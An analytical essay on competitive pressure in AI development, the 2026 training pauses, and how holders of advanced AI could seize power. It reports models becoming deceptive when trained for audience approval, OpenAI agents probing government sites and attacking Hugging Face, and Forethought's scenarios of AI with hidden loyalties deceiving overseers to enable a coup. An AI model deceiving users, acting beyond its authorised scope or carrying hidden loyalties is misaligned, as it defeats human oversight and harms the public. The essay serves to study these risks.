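Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, whereas in the original race model ignorance of capabilities makes everyone safer. Both results can hold. Ignorance may make teams more cautious when they make a single choice and can't bargain, but companies that have agreed to slow down need to know that the others are keeping their word.

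### "Moloch's Bargain"

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competition for an audience can make an AI model less honest when nobody wants it to lie. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote competing versions of sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 simulated people with different life stories, who said what they thought of each version and chose the one they preferred.

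The researchers trained each model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, which usually worked better, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Then they compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new items per task and had GPT-4o check the texts for false claims and other harmful content. The table gives the results of the second method.

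| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | Texts with false claims, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows, even though the models had explicit instructions to be truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, which became more successful and more accurate. In one example of a false claim, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also became more common.

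The paper's headline figures are harder to interpret. Its abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from different training methods, and the 6.3% means that the trained model did 6.3 percentage points better than an even split. The election figures combine results from two different models. The 188.6% increase in disinformation is from a low base, rising from 1.7 to 4.8 posts in every hundred.

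Deception can't explain most of the commercial gain. After training, Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of their contests, 5.9 percentage points above an even split, but the share containing a false claim rose by only 0.3 points. Even if each additional false claim had turned a certain loss into a certain win, these claims would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points. If the seller replaced every flagged pitch with an untrained one that won half the time, the trained model would lose at most 1.3 points of its lead. An honest seller could therefore filter out the false pitches and keep most of the benefit, provided the filter caught them. But filtering would still lose some sales, so a seller who cares only about sales has no reason to do it.

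El and Zou tested part of this on real people. In 925 comparisons, participants chose the trained Llama's product description 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated result. This shows that the gain in persuasiveness was real, at least for sales, but the participants weren't spending their own money and never received a product that didn't match its description. Simulated customers don't return goods, leave angry reviews or complain to a regulator, so the experiment leaves out most of the penalties that might deter a real company from misleading customers. All the simulated people ran on one model and may have shared its biases.

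The trained models had an advantage because they competed against untrained ones, and they would lose it if every seller trained its model the same way. Two equally trained sellers would again win half the contests each, but their customers would read more false claims than before. The same change in behaviour occurs in the race model. Here, a manager could cause it without being ruthless, just by measuring sales and not checking the text.

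### Grok and the cost of weak safeguards

Elon Musk's company xAI had weak safeguards on its chatbot, Grok. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok to undress real people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. According to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, although the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. X's annual risk reports to the EU didn't mention Grok, and one classified the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item".

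The revenue from the images is unknown. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's market value, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites. If they are right, the outrage itself had financial value.

Penalties have been slow to come. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January that carries a maximum fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). xAI promised to fix the problem, but in June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found such images. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop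 Grok*, 2026). The European Commission had not finished its own investigation by early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

A large maximum fine may not deter companies that doubt they will pay it. For example, a hypothetical company with revenue of $2 billion might need to spend $25 million a year on an adequate safety team. A fine of 10% of revenue would be $200 million, so going without the team would save money on average if the chance of paying that fine were below 12.5% a year. This calculation leaves out lawsuits and lost customers, which may cost the company more than the fine.

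The Grok case shows that a developer can neglect safety for months without losing its business. It is much weaker evidence that neglect helps a developer win the race to more capable AI. Removing an image filter saves money and may attract some users, but it doesn't make the next model smarter. The race model is about precautions that slow research, such as testing a model before training it further. The companies that paused training in 2026 faced the choice of whether to accept that kind of delay.

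### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Some developers have reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a rival does. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to a risk that a rival had already created.

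That reasoning works when two models pose the same danger. If criminals can already download a model that writes good exploits, a second model with equal abilities helps them little. But the reasoning fails if each system might cause a separate accident. If each has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, adding the second raises the total risk from 10% to 19%, nearly as large an increase as the first.

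In the two-team example, such a clause can do harm or good depending on timing. If the reckless team cuts safety anyway, the clause moves both teams from the third row of the table to the second, and the chance of disaster rises from 12% to 28%. But the threat could deter the reckless team. By its own standards, that team scores 0.54 if only it cuts safety, 0.50 if both teams keep full safety, and 0.41 if both cut. It would therefore prefer to keep full safety if it expected the careful team to catch it cutting safety and respond in time.

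The deterrent depends on outsiders being able to see what happens inside a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. In September, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The rule would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) continues.

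### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI progress. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Within five months, OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefly slowed down on their own.

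OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In July, one of its security tests had turned into a real attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Some of the work had resumed by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned run was still on hold, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Some commentators suspected a marketing exercise or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders could not easily rule out either.

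OpenAI paused again in September. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. OpenAI later said this pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) contrasts the August pause with the position of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who argued that the real danger was concentrating AI in a few companies. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff he might try to coordinate a pause with other developers. Amodei published his call for a slower pace the same week, and Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026) reports that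 Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, publicly agreed within a day. Their agreement did not, however, commit any of them to stopping a particular training run.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data.) He said no incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to improve the capabilities of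 later models.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project forecasters' model put the delay to dangerous capabilities from the pause at a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

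Both descriptions can be accurate. A six-week delay to one training run may well delay the finished product by about as long and cost Anthropic sales. But the company's other research continues, and it can still use its unreleased models. When the larger run starts, it can use the methods researchers developed in the meantime, so the delay sets research back by much less than six weeks.

Waiting before using each new model for research has a larger effect because the delay recurs with every model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model to estimate that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by about four months. Lifland's estimates for similar milestones are in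 the same range. All these figures depend heavily on how fast AI can improve itself, which nobody knows well. They also apply only if the rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, and Anthropic has adopted its version only as an experiment.

### Whether the pauses fit the race model

Two leading companies slowed down without a binding agreement, which is consistent with the race model. In that model, a leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows. The August pause lasted two weeks, the September one lasted 11 days, and Anthropic's delay has lasted about six weeks so far, while American developers are typically up to a few months apart. None of the companies clearly gave up its place in the race, so the pauses are about as long as one would expect from the model.

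OpenAI's behaviour fits the experiment less well in another respect. Its revenue from April to June was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and some of its investors were disappointed, according to 刘. Players who had fallen behind in the experiment took more risks, but OpenAI paused twice. The most likely explanation is the risk of private setbacks, which later models included. OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company, and one more incident could have brought lawsuits or stricter regulation. OpenAI may also have given up less by pausing training than it appeared to, because it was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

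*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers a more hopeful explanation of why companies accept such costs. It describes a "Race to the Top", in which careful companies attract better staff and their competitors copy them. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in it. In the race model, safety would then raise a team's score as well as lower it. Amodei is a chief executive describing his own company's strategy, but investors at least did not react badly to the November delay. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly as investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter.

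So the pauses refute only the crudest version of the argument, in which competition forces every company to cut every precaution. A pause long enough for rivals to overtake the company that paused would be much harder to reconcile with the race model. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the technology safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In the race model, that fear counts as enmity, which makes even a careful team take more risks.

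## How the first holders of advanced AI could seize power

The race model ends when a team succeeds in building AI that works as intended. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied what the winner might do next. The report assumes AI far more capable than any in 2025, able to outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and hacking. A handful of people who controlled such AI, or even one person, might be able to take over a country, including an established democracy.

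### Why plotters have needed other people

Like Amodei, Forethought stresses that rulers depend on people who can refuse their orders. It argues that even dictators depend on such people, and that this dependence naturally spreads power through society.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how the dependence works. He says that most soldiers want to avoid fighting their own countrymen and to end up on the winning side, so plotters try to convince everyone that they have already won. They capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and count on doubters to stay silent because each one thinks he is alone. Some call the top commanders to a meeting, declare that everyone there has agreed to the coup, and wait to see if anybody objects. A small part of an army can seize power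 this way, though it may not keep it. In Ghana, Davidson says, one military government handed power back after discontent spread through the rest of society.

An elected leader can also carry out an "executive coup" by removing the checks on his power one at a time, for instance by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups by force between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts have been rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be too.

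Refusal has also mattered outside coups. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that the world avoided nuclear war because people kept enough control over the weapons, and questions whether military AI would leave people room to disobey.

### AI that obeys only its leaders

The first of Forethought's three risk factors is an AI workforce loyal to the people at the top of an institution. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one example, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits too, but managers reply that these would slow the work. In another, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but gives no clear guidance on which comes first.

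Better rules are hard to write because leaders have legitimate authority. An army whose machines questioned every order would be useless, and a machine may not know enough to tell whether an order is legal. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for whether those instructions are legal. If armies keep that arrangement after machines have replaced the operators, nobody will be left to refuse an illegal order. Davidson told AXRP that a robot army that obeyed the president might be legal in the United States, although it would go against the intention of the Constitution, whose framers never imagined one.

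Davidson thinks it would be enough for 10% of the machines to be loyal if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Loyal AI could also help a leader without carrying weapons. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use in full because they lack staff. With cheap, obedient AI officials, a president could have every opponent's tax returns and campaign accounts checked for violations while leaving his supporters alone.

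### Loyalties that nobody can see

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve their users while secretly working for someone else. Forethought considers company executives the most likely people to arrange this, because they control development. An official, a senior employee or a foreign government might also try. AI systems help build their successors, so a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next until it reached systems that a government or army depends on. Researchers have already trained experimental models that hide their aims, but in 2025 this kind of deception was basic and easy to detect.

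A president can openly demand an AI's obedience and claim it as his right, but a company would have the harder task of keeping an AI's loyalty secret for years. Davidson told AXRP that someone could expose the plot long afterwards by running a new test on an old copy of the model. Secret loyalties would also be hard to hide in an automated army, which would use hundreds of different AI systems on different equipment and have its own security experts looking for foreign sabotage.

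Davidson's interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised another difficulty. A company that can build a model to deceive everyone else has reason to worry that the model is deceiving the company too. Filan thought that even a one-in-twenty chance of this might put off an executive with a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the company would have much better tests than outsiders, and might have been willing to release the model despite the risk. But he accepted that a company planning a coup would probably have to get its AI into the army faster than its competitors, and that a company worried about losing control might not dare to do that.

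### Abilities that only a few people have

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to AI that could decide a struggle for power. Forethought expects the number of frontier developers to shrink as costs rise, especially if one company automates AI research and pulls ahead, or if a government merges several companies into a single project. Access could also narrow within each developer. Executives might demand a version of the model without safeguards, and once AI did the research, few employees would be left to notice how the executives used it.

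In one of the report's calculations, a single project in 2030 has AI systems equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers. The calculation assumes that these systems will need no more computation than a human brain for the same work and will work five times as many hours as a person. This is an extreme forecast, but the argument holds with a much smaller workforce. If the lower figure were 10,000 times too high, the project would still have the equivalent of 500,000 workers. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and its managers had to keep all of them willing to work.

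Exclusive access to the best AI also makes the other two risks worse. A president could ask it how to get obedient AI systems into the army, and an executive could have it do research that human colleagues would report.

### One scenario from start to finish

Forethought combines the three factors in an invented story about Nathan Reeves, the head of a US government programme called Project Prometheus.

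| What happens | What must be true |
|---|---|
| In 2030, the government puts all frontier AI development under Reeves | It centralises the work and gives one person very broad authority |
| Reeves replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him | AI can do all of their work, and nobody with power over him objects |
| Fearing that Pentagon officials will misuse the technology, he consults an AI adviser that only he can use, and it suggests hidden loyalties | The adviser is willing to help, and nobody else reads the conversation |
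| His AI workforce makes each new generation secretly loyal to him | The loyalty survives every generation, and the AI isn't deceiving Reeves as well |
| Outside organisations test the systems and find nothing | The project is far ahead of everyone who could inspect its work |
| The army deploys drones, tanks and communications loyal to Reeves | Machines can fight without people, and the army relies on one source for them |
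| The president escalates a foreign conflict, and Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state | No other force can or will stop him, and enough of the country goes along afterwards |

With this many steps, small changes in the probability of each one greatly change the plot's overall chance of success. If each of the seven assumptions had a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the plot would have a 48% chance of success. At 70% each, the chance would be 8%, and at 50%, less than 1%. But these figures apply to only one route to power, and others require fewer assumptions. For example, a president who openly gets an obedient robot army doesn't need hidden loyalties or a technical lead.

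Davidson told AXRP that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". He arrived at it by imagining two uncertain steps with a 40% chance each, which gives 16%, not 10%, and then wondered whether to add the chances for the company route and the government route. The guess shows how seriously he takes the danger, but it isn't evidence of how likely a coup is.

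### Plotters who already have access

The people who might stage such a coup are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies. They already have lawful access to the technology, so they don't need to steal an account, trick a chatbot or wait for a free copy. An executive may also be able to order a version without the filter that blocks customers' dangerous requests. Of the four conditions for the full claim about ruthless actors, access is therefore the easiest to meet here.

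Davidson considers coups a more important risk than AI-assisted terrorism or hacking, and second only to AI itself seizing control. He argues that very few people want to kill everyone, and that nearly everybody powerful wants to stop those who do. But many people want more power, and some of them will be in charge of advanced AI.

Lawful access doesn't make someone ruthless, though, and most executives and generals will never consider a coup. Forethought suspects that many of those who would consider one are opportunists who would act only if they happened to gain the means. Companies have also seldom overthrown governments. Davidson's main example is the American fruit business that arranged a coup in a poor country. He knows of no weapons manufacturer that has tried, and suggests this is because manufacturers would have needed soldiers to use their weapons and competitors to join in. Autonomous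 weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI supplier would have no need for competitors' help.

### How the assumptions look in late 2026

One of them already looks partly true. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some staff want to use future frontier models only internally, while others want to stop training them. Several employees said their executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

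OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company was also responsible for how it used its own models, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

The sources were mostly anonymous and did not say how large the gap was, but there is public evidence of it. Mills writes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. A company with such a model has an advantage over the officials who are supposed to supervise it.

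At least two rival companies have models of this kind, so no one yet has the exclusive access described in the Prometheus story. The companies are holding the models back because they struggle to control them. Someone plotting a coup would want an AI that obeys, and Forethought considers an attempt less likely if the AI is obviously pursuing its own goals. The danger may be greater later, when a company believes it can control its model but hasn't yet released it.

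The companies also still need their employees. More than two dozen people talked to a journalist about secret models, a kind of human check that an all-AI workforce would remove. Staff who disagree with their managers can leave for a competitor, sign a public letter or refuse to do the work.

According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handled 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs in 2025. Forethought named the same three companies as leaders in April 2025, so the predicted narrowing to one or two leaders hasn't happened.

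Armies are furthest from what the scenario describes. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, with AI helping to plan operations. It predicts that armed forces will adopt AI agents over the next few years for work such as logistics, maintenance and hacking. These uses speed up commanders' staff work, but nobody could use them to surround a government building without soldiers.

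### Whether rivals, slow armies or institutions would stop a coup

Competition between AI companies should make hidden loyalties much harder to use. Davidson told the podcast AXRP that two developers could inspect each other's models. An army could let one company's AI control a robot and give another company's AI the power to shut it down. These checks work only if the rival is capable enough to notice a hidden loyalty. It may be, since in 2026 OpenAI needed only a few months to catch up with Anthropic's best hacking model.

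Rivals offer much less protection against a president, who can demand the same obedience from every supplier. Nobody outside the government can install their own AI on the government's robots, however good that AI is. Competition can even help a government get its way. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, several other companies accepted the contract term that Anthropic had refused.

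Physical force is also slow to automate. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight obstacles to adoption, including a resistant culture, bureaucracy, limited industry and the difficulty of fitting new systems together. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI, told the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez that he expects it to take decades for war to become too fast for human thought. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds under favourable conditions that war may not offer. Although AI has improved enormously since then, war has not become more orderly.

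All this is strong evidence against an automated army in 2030. It is weaker evidence against one in later years, because a government in a hurry would be tempted to weaken two of Steckler's obstacles, testing requirements and oversight. These slow the Pentagon down, but they are also how it might discover that its robots would obey an illegal order. An executive coup also wouldn't need robots if one person gained control of the courts, police and civil servants by other means.

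Institutions can also fight back. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar accepts that voters, civil society, the media and other powerful people would resist a takeover if they could tell what was happening. In 2026, a judge suspended the wider ban on Anthropic within a month. But the ban was an abrupt order in a public dispute, and Hadshar worries more about changes that happen too fast for people to follow or that AI advisers describe misleadingly.

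Gradual change could also be hard to resist. In a conversation with the podcaster Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar warned that power could become concentrated in a few hands without any deliberate grab. Taxes are one way this might happen. If most government revenue came from a few AI companies, politicians would depend less on citizens' work and more on the companies' goodwill. Some oil-rich governments have become less accountable for similar reasons.

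*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a useful standard for these stories. Concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe, so anyone who predicts one has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available ways to correct it fail. In the Prometheus story, the explanation is secrecy and an enormous technical lead, but neither is secure while competitors and human staff remain. The explanation in the gradual story is weaker, because slow change leaves time for elections and court cases.

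### When fear of a coup leads to one

The plotters in Forethought's fictional scenarios mostly don't think of themselves as ruthless. One of them, Reeves, wants to keep his technology away from the Pentagon. In another scenario, a group of officers acts because it believes the civilian government will ruin the country's security. Hadshar warns that publicity about the danger could lead people to seize power because they expect someone else to do it first.

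Suppose a faction rates a future in which nobody seizes power at 10, one in which it rules at 6, and one in which its rival rules at 0. If it is sure its own coup would work, it does better by striking whenever it thinks the rival is more than 40% likely to strike, because waiting is worth less than 6. The rival may see any precaution the faction takes as preparation for a coup, and raise its own estimate of the chance that the faction will strike. The two could end up fighting for power even if both would prefer that nobody seized it.

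A president could also use fear of a coup as a pretext for taking over an AI company, claiming that its chief executive was becoming dangerous. That claim might even be true. Hadshar points out that stronger government oversight makes it harder for a company to plot a coup but could make it easier for officials. Safeguards should therefore do more than transfer control from one possible plotter to another.

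### The proposed safeguards

Forethought recommends that developers train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and that outside auditors check it for hidden loyalties. It also recommends security measures that apply even to a company's most senior executives. Governments, it says, should buy military AI from several independent suppliers and ensure that no single person can command enough of it to take over. A leader could remove some of these safeguards, but doing so would alert other people, and the safeguards might still deter an opportunist.

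Law-abiding AI, which sounds like the simplest of these measures, is difficult because laws are often unclear in the crises where they matter most. An AI that deferred to the highest court in every unclear case would help the judges if they were the ones seizing power. Filan observed that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and Davidson agreed on AXRP that AI trained to enforce today's law might lock in too much. He suggested that the AI could predict how judges acting reasonably and in good faith would decide, which is sensible but leaves a great deal up to whoever trains it.

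In 2025, Forethought placed some hope in contracts, because a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. When this proposal was tested in 2026, the Pentagon couldn't rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could punish the company and buy elsewhere. Having several suppliers protects an army against one company's hidden loyalties, but also makes it easier to replace any supplier that insists on limits. Legislation that binds the government and every supplier would avoid this problem, though an executive who controlled the legislature could have it repealed.

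### Sharing access or restricting it

Nobody can check a group that alone has a dangerous capability, but giving the capability to everyone also gives it to criminals. Hadshar acknowledges that a single holder would make the misuse of biological weapons much less likely, and that a developer without competitors would have less reason to neglect safety.

Invented figures can illustrate how the two dangers change as more organisations gain access. Suppose each organisation has a 3% chance of letting the capability reach criminals and a 1% chance of trying to seize power with it. Suppose also that each of the other organisations with access has a 50% chance of stopping such an attempt.

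| Organisations with access | Chance that criminals get it | Chance that someone seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | 6% | 1% |
| 5 | 14% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.02% |
| 200 | Nearly 100% | Practically zero |

Adding a second holder of advanced AI doesn't reduce the risk of a coup, because it doubles the number of possible plotters while halving each one's chance of success. The next few reduce it a great deal. About ten holders provide almost all of the protection, and each extra one mostly gives criminals another chance. The holders must be independent for this to work, so ten agencies that answer to the same president count as one.

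Forethought proposes different access rules for different AI abilities. General help with strategy and analysis should usually be public, because it is useful to everyone and most dangerous when only one side has it. Military abilities should stay restricted, and several branches of government should supervise them. Hacking tools should go first to the people who protect critical systems, under close monitoring, and to others later.

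Project Glasswing followed a similar order for hacking, but Anthropic chose its participants largely for the software they maintain. Someone choosing holders to prevent a coup would include the legislature, opposition parties and independent auditors, even though they have little software to repair. These groups could use the model on the developer's computers, with every request recorded, so they would have no copy for criminals to steal.

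The same arrangement could apply to the models that Anthropic and OpenAI now keep to themselves. Some of the people Mills describes see internal-only use as a solution, where companies sell finished products but don't give customers the models. That would keep the strongest AI away from most criminals, but only a company's own staff could then tell what its executives were doing with it. Outsiders who report to neither the company nor the president could inspect the models without a public release.

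## Whether an early advantage for the ruthless would last

A successful coup could make an early advantage permanent within days. Otherwise, the advantage lasts only if everyone else fails to catch up. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explains why others can usually catch up and where that reasoning fails. He was writing about AI systems with their own goals, but much of what he says also applies to criminals, companies and states.

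### Copying the winner's strategy

Building on an argument by Jessica Taylor, Christiano imagines that such AI systems control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems have. If every group is as good at gaining influence as the AI systems are, then by symmetry each ends up with as much as the AI systems do, and people as a whole keep 99%.

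The strategy-stealing assumption is that people can keep up in this way because, for any strategy the AI systems could use, a group of people of similar size has an analogous one that gains it a similar amount of "flexible influence". This is influence, such as money, that its owner can decide how to use later. "Stealing" a strategy means copying it. The term comes from the mathematics of games such as Hex, where the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method.

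Suppose a criminal group owns 1% of everything and doubles its income with AI agents. Once lawful businesses use the same agents and double their income too, the criminals are twice as rich but still have a 1% share. Something like this happened in early 2026, when members of underground forums started using Claude for programming at about the same time as the software industry.

Christiano treats the assumption as a reasonable default with exceptions. The researcher Wei Dai commented on the post that it would be better to call it a goal, because people may have to work hard to make it true. Defenders in computer security have to do that work, since they can't yet use agents as freely as attackers can.

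### Where copying fails

Christiano gives the example of a 1% minority that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The other 99% can't copy this, because they would be threatening to destroy what they want to keep. But a hospital facing ordinary extortion by a ransomware gang doesn't need a threat of its own if it has good backups and the police can find the gang. The copying argument therefore still holds for most criminal threats, but it fails if a small group can credibly threaten a catastrophe.

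Christiano also worries that an AI system could gain an advantage over people by releasing a plague or wrecking the ecosystems they depend on, since it might need neither people nor ecosystems. This exception is weaker for ruthless people, who need both and may catch a disease they release, unless they are willing to die or believe they have a vaccine.

Recklessness is harder to deal with. Someone who cares less about a disaster can take profitable risks that others refuse, as the race model showed for AI developers. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, a later post by Dai, illustrates this with a small game between two players who start out equal. Player A assigns a value of 3 to winning, 2 to B winning, and 0 to a disaster in which both lose. Player B assigns 3 to winning and 0 to the other two outcomes.

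A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of disaster. If A passes, B gets the same three options, and if both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. B would press, because a 60% chance of winning is better than 50% for a player who doesn't mind a disaster. A therefore faces this choice:

| A's move | A wins | B wins | Both lose | Value to A |
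|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 60% | 0% | 40% | 1.8 |
| Pass, after which B presses | 0% | 60% | 40% | 1.2 |
| Surrender | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.0 |

A surrenders, and B wins everything without pressing the button. A could have copied B's strategy, and even had the first chance to use it, but would have hated the likely result. Taylor's argument assumes that the players divide a fixed total, so one player's loss is always another's gain, but this is false whenever both can lose.

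In this game, a penalty or a better defence could remove B's reason to press. If it cut B's chance of winning after a press to 45%, B would do better to pass. A could then safely pass too, giving both an even chance, and the careful player wouldn't have to become reckless.

People may also refuse to copy a strategy because they think it is wrong. Refusing puts them at only a limited disadvantage if they can use a similar strategy that they find acceptable. A bank, for example, can use AI agents to reduce its costs without using them to rob anyone. But a majority has no good equivalent to theft. Suppose 1% of people are thieves and own 1% of all wealth. They would nearly double their wealth by stealing 1% of what everyone else owns, but if the majority stole from them at the same rate, it would gain only about one dollar for every 10,000 it already has. The majority therefore has to respond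 to theft with locks and police.

Ruthless actors may also pursue power more single-mindedly. If a group with 1% of resources spent all of them on gaining influence, and everyone else spent only a tenth of theirs, the group would account for about 9% of the total spent on influence. Christiano thinks that caring more about the long-term future gives an AI system at most a one-time advantage, after which each side's share stays stable. Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the future's potential value. Ordinary criminals are probably at a disadvantage, since many of them cheat one another and spend what they steal. The advantage is more realistic for a government that puts control of its population ahead of everything else.

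Finally, people can't copy a strategy they don't understand, and Dai argued that they might fail to grasp an AI system's more complex ones. Christiano replied that they wouldn't need to understand them, because they could tell their own AI to make money and make sure they stayed in control of it. That works only if their AI is about as good as their rival's and does what they ask. It also has to work before the rival seizes power, for example by surrounding the government with robots.

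### How long faster growth has to last

A ruthless group might grow faster than others if they couldn't or wouldn't copy it. For example, if the group started with 1% of all resources and grew by 60% a year while everyone else grew by 40%, the ratio of its resources to everyone else's would rise each year by a factor of 1.6/1.4, or about 1.14. The ratio would start at 1 to 99, so it would have to rise 99-fold for the group to own half of everything, which would take ln 99 ÷ ln(1.6/1.4), or about 34 years. If the group grew by 100% a year instead, it would take about 13 years.

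The table gives the group's share if it grows faster for a limited time and then at the same rate as everyone else.

| How long the faster growth lasts | Share if it grows 60% a year | Share if it grows 100% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 5 years | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| 10 years | 3.7% | 26% |
| 20 years | 13% | 93% |

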